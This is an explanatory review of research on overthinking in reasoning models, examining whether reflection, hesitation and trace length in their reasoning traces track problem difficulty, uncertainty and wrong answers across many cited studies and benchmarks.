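# Does hesitation in a reasoning model's trace track difficulty, uncertainty and error?

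## Why do models keep reconsidering trivial problems?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text, called a trace, before it answers. Researchers call it overthinking when such a model uses far more tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) than a question needs, usually after it has already reached the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues published the first systematic study, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in 2024. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. It reached 5 within 39 tokens, then produced another 862 in which it reached 5 twelve more times, using counted objects, subtraction, algebra, binary and Roman numerals. On average, the reasoning models in the study used about twenty times as many tokens on this sum as conventional language models.

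Chen and colleagues also counted the "solutions" in each response, using a second language model to divide the text into stretches that each contain an explicit answer. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.5, 3.1 and 3.2 solutions on the three sets, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.5, 4.3 and 4.3. Within MATH-500, both models produced more solutions on easier problems. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 at levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 at levels 4 and 5, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. These differences are smaller than one solution, and total response length rose with difficulty throughout. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), which covers the same two model families, reports that changes of approach also increased with difficulty.

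Among responses that contained a correct answer somewhere, the first solution was already right in more than 92% of cases. Later solutions supplied the first correct answer in fewer than 8%.

Later open models behave similarly. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 1,880 correct traces from four of them, cut each trace after each step, and forced the model to answer at every cut. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps were dispensable, depending on the model and the benchmark, and in six of the eight model-benchmark pairings the median trace needed only its first step. For all four models, the dispensable share was larger at the easiest level of MATH-500 than at the hardest. This measure can overstate how much of a trace is dispensable, because a model that can do a school sum without any trace will pass the test after one step, whatever that step contains.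 Many models can answer simple questions without a trace. On those in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models running without a reasoning phase scored between 81% and 97%. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) applies the same kind of test to simple queries outside mathematics. None of this work covers the commercial flagship models of 2026.

### What the extra rounds accomplish

Counting solutions doesn't show what happens between one answer and the next. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model read every trace line by line and marked each candidate answer, meaning each point where the trace states an answer and could stop. Human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The researchers counted the text between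 two successive candidate answers as a reflection, and an automatic checker graded both answers. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and corrective if it changes from wrong to right.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer. Those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

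Some of the confirmatory reflections behind the 90% figure may contain no checking, because Kang and colleagues instructed the extracting model to mark every line that presents an answer, even one that only repeats or boxes an answer from a few lines before. Many traces could also benefit from reflection even if only a small share of reflections are corrective. For example, a trace with seven candidate answers in which the model corrects its one mistake contributes one corrective reflection and five confirmatory ones.

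The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and here the result runs against what one would expect of a careful solver. Six of the eight models gave more candidate answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, than on AIME 2024, a hard competition paper. The exceptions are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The figures of Kang and colleagues also show something that the count alone hides:

| Model | Candidate answers, AIME 2024 | Candidate answers, MATH-500 | Tokens after first candidate, AIME 2024 | Tokens after first candidate, MATH-500 |
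|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 3.64 | 5.79 | 2,320 | 1,868 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.50 | 2.47 | 1,116 | 444 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.84 | 4.52 | 1,256 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.27 | 6.94 | 3,676 | 2,345 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 3.55 | 6.32 | 3,090 | 2,309 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.22 | 3.01 | 923 | 386 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 3.85 | 9.32 | 6,424 | 5,936 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 3.65 | 6.34 | 3,450 | 2,194 |

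In every row, the text after the first candidate answer is shorter on the easy set. Most of these models reconsider more often on easy problems, but each reconsideration is brief. A larger fraction of their trace also comes after the first answer on easy problems, because that answer appears so early. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH-500 come after it, compared with about a quarter on AIME 2024.

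The late rounds on easy problems also have some value. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rises from 92.2% at the first candidate answer to 97.4% at the end, while on AIME 2024 it rises only from 81.7% to 82.1%. Part of the MATH-500 gain may be an artefact, because a line that the extractor wrongly marks as a first answer will usually be counted as incorrect. Kang and colleagues also tested the value of late rounds more directly by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This halved the length of its MATH-500 traces and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Detector errors account for some of that loss too, since the same method lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.2 points, even though first answers there were almost as accurate as final ones. Reconsideration on easy problems therefore seems to add a few points of accuracy at most, while using roughly half the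 tokens.

Models learn well from traces full of late reflections, which is odd given how little those reflections change. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, which made six training sets. At each cut, they closed the reasoning and had the model that wrote the trace give its final answer. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate answer per example had 6,754 problems and the set with six had 3,405. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

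When trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, the two students scored on average 4.05 points higher with six candidate answers per example than with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the advantage was 3.8 points, of which later reflection contributed 1.15. In a further experiment, raising the share of examples containing a corrective reflection from none to all did not make the students better at replacing a wrong candidate with a right one. Students trained on six candidate answers did write more after their first answer, by an average of 5,636 tokens, than those trained on one. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the repeated rounds improve first answers by showing a student several ways to approach the same problem.

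### Excess length and self-doubt

A long trace on an easy question may contain no reconsideration. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reconsideration from mere excess length. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GSM8K-Zero, a set of questions that need almost no calculation. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then classified each trace as "overthinking with self-doubt" if it was needlessly long and kept verifying information that was already correct, "overthinking without self-doubt" if it was only too long, and "non-overthinking" otherwise.

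More than 80% of traces counted as overthinking on each of the three sets, including 92% on GSM8K-Zero. Self-doubt appeared in only 5.9% of traces on GSM8K and 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero, but in 62% on MATH-500. By this measure, most of the excess on trivial questions is wordiness, and repeated verification occurs mainly on harder problems, which is the opposite of what the candidate-answer counts suggest. The two measures can differ because a restated answer raises the candidate count without the judge labeling it self-doubt. The judge is also a single model with no fixed threshold for what is too long, and Peng and colleagues list their reliance on it as a limitation.

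Their explanation is that the model defers too much to the user, an idea they borrow from social comparison theory in psychology. To counter this, they told the model to check first whether the question lacks any information and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On GSM8K-Zero, this instruction raised the 32B model's accuracy from 72.9% to 89.6%. Because the instruction asks for both scrutiny and brevity, the gain cannot show that deference was the cause. On GSM8K, the instruction even raised the share of self-doubting traces from 5.9% to 17.2%.

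The model that scored 72.9% also scored 94.2% on GSM8K, whose problems require real calculation. A question can be trivial to a person, or trivial once someone works it through, and still be one the model tends to get wrong.

### The first-impression account

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, base an explanation on such questions. They propose that when the model reads a question, it forms a rough, unwritten guess at the answer, which they call an internal bias. It then works through the problem and reaches a result. The next token determines whether the trace ends or begins a reflection. The model draws heavily on the text of the question when computing that token, which reactivates the guess. If the guess and the result agree, a short check is usually enough, but if they differ, the model starts another check. That check returns the same result and the guess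 remains, so the cycle can repeat.

DeepSeek-R1's trace on the number of Rs in "strawberry" shows this pattern. The model's immediate answer is two, but spelling out the word gives three. The trace reaches three many times, with remarks such as "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" in between. It also includes reasoning about how the word sounds and a supposed dictionary check before the model settles on three.

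To measure the model's initial guess, which is normally hidden, the researchers ended the reasoning phase before it began and forced an immediate answer, 64 times per question with varied prompts. They then measured the gap between these direct answers and the answer the model gave after reasoning, using the average absolute difference for numerical tasks and the share of direct answers that disagreed for multiple-choice tasks. In the paper's tables, which cover three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, the half of the questions with the wider gap had traces 21% to 43% longer than the other half. Reflection markers, words such as "wait" that often open a reflection, were also more frequent in that half.

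Harder questions might produce both wild guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues counter that the text up to the first answer was about equally long whether the gap was wide or narrow. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because two questions can take the same effort to answer and still leave the model more sure of one answer than the other. Also, when answers are numerical, large correct values leave room for large gaps. The case for a causal link therefore has to rest on two interventions, both on a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

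In one experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the trace stated an answer, leaving the model only its own reasoning to look at. The text after the first answer shrank by between 31% and 54% across five datasets. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, partly because some traces that had been stuck in a loop now ended. (The largest rise, ten points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of thirty.) The shorter text fits the account, but it would fit others as well, because deleting the question should also reduce any checking that involves rereading it.

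Injecting a bias is a sharper test because the question stays the same. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences asserting a wrong count for 500 letter-counting questions where guess and result were close together, and on sentences asserting the right count for 500 where they were far apart. Control models were trained on sentences about unrelated words. The model with the planted wrong belief wrote 455 tokens per question, compared with 356 for its control, and its accuracy was 83.4% rather than 89.5%. The model with the planted right belief wrote 412 tokens, compared with 601 for its control, and its accuracy was 76.6% rather than 67.0%. The planted belief affected the answers as well as the amount of checking, and total length can't be used to separate the two effects. Still, it is hard to see why traces on unchanged questions would grow by more than a quarter unless the model's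 prior belief about the answer matters.

### Insurance, habit or conflict

One simpler explanation is that models check their work as a precaution against error. Many reasoning models learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so extra text carries no penalty. Zhai and colleagues describe this with a small formal model in which a problem requires *K* successful advances. At each step, the reasoning model can attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability *p*, write idle text such as a verification, or stop. It earns a reward of 1 if it has at least *K* successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Another attempt can never lower the chance of reward, and they prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

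The result assumes that the model can't tell when it has succeeded. A policy that could observe its *K*th success would stop there, after *K*/*p* attempts on average, and collect the reward with certainty. The lack of a penalty for extra checks therefore explains why a model with any remaining doubt would keep checking. If the model has no doubt, the reward gives it no reason either to check or to stop checking.

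For easy problems, this account predicts that models will check almost everywhere, however unlikely a mistake is. If length is even a slight disadvantage, for example because the context window is finite, models should also check most often where each check is short. The many brief rounds on MATH-500 seem to fit this prediction, as do the few points of accuracy they add. But after Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview on trimmed versions of its own responses, it used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH-500 at the same accuracy, so much of its original checking was unnecessary.

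Checking can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, a possibility the formal model excludes by treating all progress as permanent. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer after each step of a trace and found many cases where the model had the right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. On questions combining text and images, this happened in about 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones. Those rates probably overstate the danger, since they count any intermediate answer that matches the key, including lucky guesses. In Kang and colleagues' data, which include only answers the model gave without being forced, further reasoning helped slightly on balance.

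The simplest explanation is habit. If the traces in the training data go over their answers several times, a model trained on them will do the same, whether or not there is anything to check. The amount of reflection on easy problems should then be fairly constant and depend largely on the training examples rather than the question. The 5,636 additional tokens that Kang and colleagues' student models produced are direct evidence for this. Chen and colleagues also noticed what looks like a routine, in which the second solution in a trace often repeats the method of the first and the third tries another. Zhai and colleagues found that QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking had nearly the same share of dispensable steps each time they solved a given problem, and interpret the length of their traces as a matter of style. DeepSeek-R1 and its 7B distillation varied more between attempts, which suggests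 that habit affects some models more than others. Habit is also compatible with insurance, because a teacher trained with a reward that ignored length can pass its long traces on to students that were never trained with that reward.

The conflict explanation makes the most distinctive prediction, which is that models should repeatedly check easy questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", but not easy questions where their first guess is right. Habit would not predict the effect of the planted beliefs, and neither would insurance if the model checked every answer the same amount. Insurance could explain the effect if the model checks more when it is less sure, and a contrary belief makes it less sure of its result.

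Conflict alone does not easily explain why QwQ-32B-Preview produced thirteen solutions for the sum of 2 and 3. Nobody seems to have measured the model's immediate guess, but it is presumably 5, which matches the result. Dang and colleagues themselves report that some reflection remains when guess and result nearly coincide. Conflict therefore adds to a level of checking that has some other source, most likely habit and a reward that did not penalize length. The increase can be modest. In the letter-counting experiment, planting a wrong belief added about 100 tokens to a baseline of 356.

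## Do harder problems bring more reflection?

Reflection includes any passage in which a trace doubts, checks, revises or restarts earlier work, and harder problems bring more of it by some measures but not others. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how often thirteen words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "but", appeared in traces. They mainly studied two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on five mathematics benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. The average count was between 0 and 120 per problem and rose with benchmark difficulty. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models showed the same trend. Kang and colleagues counted candidate answers instead, and found that six of their eight models gave fewer on AIME 2024 than on the much easier MATH-500.

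Part of this contradiction comes from comparing different models. The two exceptions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, belong to families in which Yu and colleagues saw markers rise with difficulty, so the two measures agree for them. The measures still conflict for Qwen3, where markers also rise but Qwen3-8B gives fewer candidate answers on harder problems.

### Before and after the first answer

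The two measures also cover different parts of a trace. Marker counts include the whole trace, while candidate-answer counts leave out any doubts before the first answer.

The choice of what to count can reverse a trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model reconsiders once before its first answer to an easy problem and five times afterwards, restating the answer at the end of each round. On a hard problem, it reconsiders 14 times before its first answer and twice afterwards. Total reflections rise from 6 to 16, while candidate answers fall from 6 to 3. A researcher who counts reflection markers and one who counts answers would therefore disagree about whether the harder problem brought more reflection, even if neither miscounted.

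The text before the first answer gets longer as problems get harder, and the data support this part of the explanation well. Kang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B imply roughly 2,500 tokens before the first candidate answer on MATH-500 and roughly 11,000 on AIME 2024. The text after that answer grows by only about 1,300 tokens between the two benchmarks.

Puzzles offer some further support. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. A program extracted each distinct solution from the traces and a simulator checked it. On small puzzles, the right solution tended to come early, followed by wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the right solution came late, after wrong ones. These results show when the model first reached a right answer, but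 it can give a wrong answer long before that.

Yu and colleagues did not count markers separately before and after the first answer, so it is conjecture that the additional markers on hard problems come before it, though a reasonable one, since most of the additional text is there. The "two afterwards" in the example is less secure, because text after the first answer is longer on hard problems and may well contain more markers, even if the model completes fewer rounds from one answer to the next. The explanation requires only a large enough increase in markers before the first answer, not a decrease after it.

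These data also don't show why the number of rounds falls. Each check of a hard problem takes longer, which leaves less room for another, and that alone would lower the number. The number would also fall if the model had less left to check, which may be the case after it has already expressed doubt about its steps fourteen times.

### Which kinds of reasoning increase

A marker count also combines different activities, which may not all respond to difficulty in the same way. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the paragraphs of DeepSeek-R1's traces into seventeen kinds of mental process. They labeled 9,841 paragraphs themselves and had a language model label another 267,693. Overall agreement between the model and the human annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was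 0.59 when every category had equal weight, because the model did worse on rare categories.

They then compared the share of each process with the difficulty level of problems from MATH, the set from which MATH-500 comes. Three results stand out:

- Hypothesis generation, in which the model makes an educated guess from limited evidence, took up a larger share of the trace on harder problems.
- Information organisation, in which it restates or rearranges earlier results, also took up a larger share.
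- Analogy recall, in which it turns to a familiar problem or pattern for guidance, took up a smaller share.

The same three relationships held for trace length. Chen, Wu and colleagues report only the direction of each relationship, so its strength is unclear. An activity's share of the trace can also fall while the number of times it occurs rises. Traces on the older AIME problems in the dataset averaged about 191 paragraphs, compared with 90 on MATH, and an activity whose share fell by a third would still occur more often in a trace twice as long.

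None of these three processes consists of doubting or checking earlier work. The category closest to "wait, let me check" is self-monitoring, and the analysis of difficulty includes no result for it. The findings still matter for marker counts, because a phrase such as "alternatively" can introduce either a new guess or a correction. Hypothesis generation and analogy recall also belong to the same broader group, "suggestion", so a count of the whole group would combine a share that rises with difficulty and one that falls.

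### What "harder" means

Researchers define a problem's difficulty in at least four ways: by the difficulty rating people give it, the benchmark it comes from, the number of steps its solution requires, or how often the model fails it. Even which of two problem sets is harder can depend on the definition, as shown by Yu and colleagues' results for four models before any retraining. Each cell of the table gives the failure rate and the average response length in tokens. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 high-school competition problems.

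| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.5%; 1,009 | 19.8%; 4,582 | 33.3%; 7,742 | 70.0%; 12,256 | 78.6%; 12,201 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.7%; 694 | 8.8%; 3,673 | 12.5%; 5,980 | 48.5%; 10,547 | 65.0%; 11,427 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4%; 811 | 12.4%; 4,062 | 12.7%; 5,849 | 51.5%; 10,774 | 70.8%; 11,189 |
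| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.3%; 2,094 | 13.0%; 5,096 | 24.8%; 8,484 | 61.3%; 13,138 | 71.5%; 13,287 |

Three of the four models fail more often on the grade-school problems of GSM8K than on the competition problems of MATH-500, but their responses are about five times as long on MATH-500. Across these two sets, response length tracks how hard people consider the problems rather than how often these models fail. The marker counts, which Yu and colleagues publish only as charts, also rise from GSM8K to MATH-500.

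Shojaee and colleagues point out that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 exam, while models score lower. They suggest that the older problems may have leaked into the models' training data. In the table, failure rates rise by 9 to 19 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, but average response length changes by at most 8%. Length changes so little partly because the test cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, which reduced the differences among the longest ones.

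Counting the steps a problem requires measures its difficulty without human judgment. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. But the number of moves can't be used to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributes the difference to the choice at each step. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so even a long solution can require very little search. Shojaee and colleagues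 accept part of this explanation and use the number of moves only to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

A model's own failure rate is the definition of difficulty closest to what a reader of its trace wants to know. But estimating it for a single problem takes many attempts, and it can't distinguish between problems the model always fails. It is also poorly suited to testing whether reflection signals error, because sorting problems by failure rate already sorts them by how often the model errs.

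### Where effort falls

Traces get longer as a given puzzle requires more steps, but only up to a point. Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, its 32B distillation and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The number of tokens in the trace rose with puzzle size, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, although most traces were well short of the 64,000-token limit. The fall was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

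Lawsen objected that answer length might still explain the result. He argues that the models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length, and cites an output in which one of them gave that reason. He acknowledges that the 64,000-token limit itself was not the obstacle, since it leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at about ten tokens per move, and most models collapsed before nine. He also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the test doesn't show whether the models could carry out the procedure move by move, as the original puzzle requires.

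In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes early, usually within the first 100 of more than 1,000 moves when there are ten disks. Trying to keep the answer short does not explain an illegal move at that stage.

This reply supports their claim about accuracy better than their claim about effort. They told the models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they considered in the trace. The token count therefore includes a lot of listing, and a model that listed fewer moves would appear to make less effort even if it reconsidered just as often.

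Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reduced this problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for only a few moves at a time. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. Total tokens fell from about eight disks onwards, but that alone means little because a trial ended at the first mistake. The average number of tokens per request is more useful. It rose with size while the model could still solve the puzzle and dropped once the model could not, so the length of the full answer cannot fully explain the drop.

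However, failure did not always shorten the text. When the same researchers had two copies of the model solve the puzzle in dialogue, success declined from four disks onwards, but token use stayed high. In most of these trials, the pair made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. A long exchange of this kind is evidence that the models are stuck, and being stuck may also explain a short trace on a hopeless problem.

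The other main objection concerned River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the original study had counted failures on such cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and note that most models already failed at three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test on solvable cases only, with up to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs without a large increase in tokens. In these tests, the number of tokens rose with the difficulty of finding a legal sequence of crossings and hardly depended on the number of pairs.

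Some more recent models also write less on the hardest mathematics problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) divides difficult problems into four levels of solvability. Correct solutions were rare above the lowest, easiest level. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average output on failed attempts fell from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting only failures keeps short, successful attempts out of the easiest level's average. Across all attempts, however, Kimi K2.6 used somewhat more tokens at the highest level than at the lowest.

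Models changed strategy more often per 1,000 tokens as the problems became harder. The paper's tentative interpretation is that they abandon each line of reasoning sooner. On problems like these, the number of changes per problem can fall while the rate rises, even when the definition of a reflection is agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's output was short enough on the harder problems that its rate would have to rise by more than 44% just to keep the number of changes per problem the same.

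### When length follows familiarity

A correlation between length and difficulty may also reflect what a model has seen in training. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. The researchers generated all 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid with Wilson's algorithm and solved each with A*, a standard search procedure that first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route. The training text recorded every square that A* queued or examined, followed by the path. Difficulty could therefore be measured exactly, as the number of operations A* needs, and the length of the correct trace was proportional to it.

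On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly followed the true length. On mazes from some other generators, this relationship disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five. In some of the easiest of these, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. This is convincing for their own model but transfers only partly to reasoning models. The maze model learned to imitate one procedure on one kind of input, without reinforcement learning, and its traces contain no reflections. It also failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, so the length of its output there may be a symptom of that failure and reveal little about how a working model allocates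 effort.

The experiment does show that a correlation on familiar problems is weak evidence of a general ability to adjust effort. A model that has learned to reproduce long solutions for hard problems and short ones for easy problems will produce traces that vary in the same way. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity also explains the early failures on River Crossing, since larger examples of that puzzle are probably rare on the web. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that on ordinary arithmetic, which is surely familiar, token use in GPT-OSS models follows the structure of the calculation, and more closely in the larger model. This counts against the idea that the models add the same padding to every problem, but it doesn't show whether they adjust their effort or reproduce solution lengths they have learned.

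### The count as a measure of difficulty

Yu and colleagues use the count to measure difficulty. They treat a problem as easy if the response contains up to 40 markers, moderate if it contains 41 to 80, and hard if it contains more. Because the label depends on the response, the same problem can be labelled easy in one attempt and hard in the next. They based the cut-offs on counts from two models and advise setting new ones for any other model.

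In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved a MATH-500 problem about an infinite double sum in 9,713 tokens with 115 markers. After being retrained to reflect less, the model gave the same correct answer in 1,479 tokens with 8 markers. The problem had gone from hard to easy under the fixed cut-offs, although only the model had changed.

The retraining also roughly indicates how much information the labels add. Markers and length together could reduce the reward for a correct answer by up to a fifth, and the label determined how that penalty was divided between them. For the 1.5B model, this raised average accuracy by 5.8 points and shortened responses by 53.1%. Dividing the penalty equally for every response raised accuracy by 5.5 points and shortened responses by 47.5%. Sorting by the count therefore helped only slightly, but the weights differed so little between labels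 that even a perfect measure of difficulty might not have helped much more.

Within one model and one type of task, a marker count is a reasonable way to rank groups of problems by difficulty, if the model solves a fair share of them and was trained on similar ones. Most of the evidence comes from averages over whole benchmarks, which differ in many ways besides difficulty, so it gives little support for judging how hard a single problem is from a single trace. Low counts are harder to interpret than high ones, because a trace with few reflections may come from a problem that the model solved at once or from one so much too hard for it that it ended its attempt early.

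## Do wrong answers come with longer and more hesitant traces?

Reasoning models usually write more when they are wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of that model's reasoning, credits Dimakis with first observing this in early 2025, on AIME 2024. Raoof and Dimakis turned the observation into a method that runs a model several times and keeps the shortest answer.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* independently reported the same pattern. On average, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones and changed approach 418% more often. These figures imply that wrong responses had about 1.6 times as many changes of approach per token. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

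Later studies confirmed the difference in length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that traces leading to right answers were much shorter on average than those leading to wrong ones on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer in nearly all the models it covered. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones, although the reported test statistics (t = −2.74, p = 0.032) imply that only about seven answers were wrong.

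Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, compared three models on four benchmarks, including OmniMath (olympiad-level mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives the median length in words of traces with right answers, then of those with wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
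| AIME 2024 | 5,752; 14,898 | 1,823; 11,555 | 9,432; 26,563 |
| AIME 2025 | 6,385; 14,627 | 2,560; 10,712 | 8,576; 26,202 |
| OmniMath | 4,408; 11,004 | 1,467; 6,010 | 7,302; 16,273 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2,220; 3,468 | 1,475; 5,622 | 3,296; 5,249 |

Wrong traces are longer in all twelve cells, by a factor of between 1.6 and 6.3.

The link between trace length and error weakens when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. When DeepSeek-R1 multiplied numbers of up to six digits, it was right whatever the length of the trace, and with more than twelve digits it was almost always wrong. Accuracy varied with trace length only between those sizes, rising up to a point and then falling. Models can also write short traces when they fail on problems beyond their ability, as they did on Shojaee and colleagues' largest puzzles and in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025).

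### Which kinds of hesitation increase

A longer trace has room for more of everything, so a higher count of reflections in wrong traces may only restate the difference in length. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, looked for signals that go beyond length. They defined six, all of which a program can compute without a language model as judge:

- Repetition is the greatest overlap in wording between two separate stretches of the trace.
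- Hedging is the density of expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure".
- Abandonment is the number of phrases such as "dead end", "let me try another" and "alternatively".
- Contradiction is the number of phrases such as "can't be right".
- Recomputation is based on numbers that appear at least three times in calculations.
- A length outlier is a trace much longer than other attempts at the same problem.

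They applied these signals to 960 traces by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, with 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. (The main text once gives the year as 2025, but the captions say 2024.)

The paper's main text reports that abandonment is 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones, and calls it the strongest single predictor of failure. An appendix gives the same figure for the word "alternatively" alone. Both could be roughly true if that word makes up most of the abandonment count, but the paper doesn't report whether it does. Abandonment is also a raw count per trace, so the ratio includes the effect of trace length.

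To remove that effect, Lee and colleagues sorted the traces into five bands by word count and compared right and wrong traces within each band. Both groups then had about 0.5 hedging expressions per 100 words. At that rate, a 3,000-word trace contains about 15 and a 12,000-word trace about 60. For this model, then, counting "wait" and "hmm" is little more than an indirect measure of length.

Wrong traces did contain more recomputation than right ones in the two shortest length bands. They had 14.6 instances per 100 words in the shortest band, compared with 4.9 for right traces, and 9.9 compared with 5.2 in the next. The difference did not hold in the longest band, where accuracy was lowest. Recomputation is also a doubtful measure of hesitation, because a model that tries one value after another in an equation will repeat numbers without expressing any doubt. One of the failed traces printed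 in the paper does this until it is cut off. Traces of similar length can also come from different problems, some of which involve more arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues then built a training method, DASH, on a related idea. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer a problem several times, compares the rewards, and gives every token in a response the same credit or blame. DASH instead divides the trace at each candidate answer. It rewards stretches that lead to a right candidate and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one, so a trace that reaches the right answer and later abandons it still earns credit for the first part.

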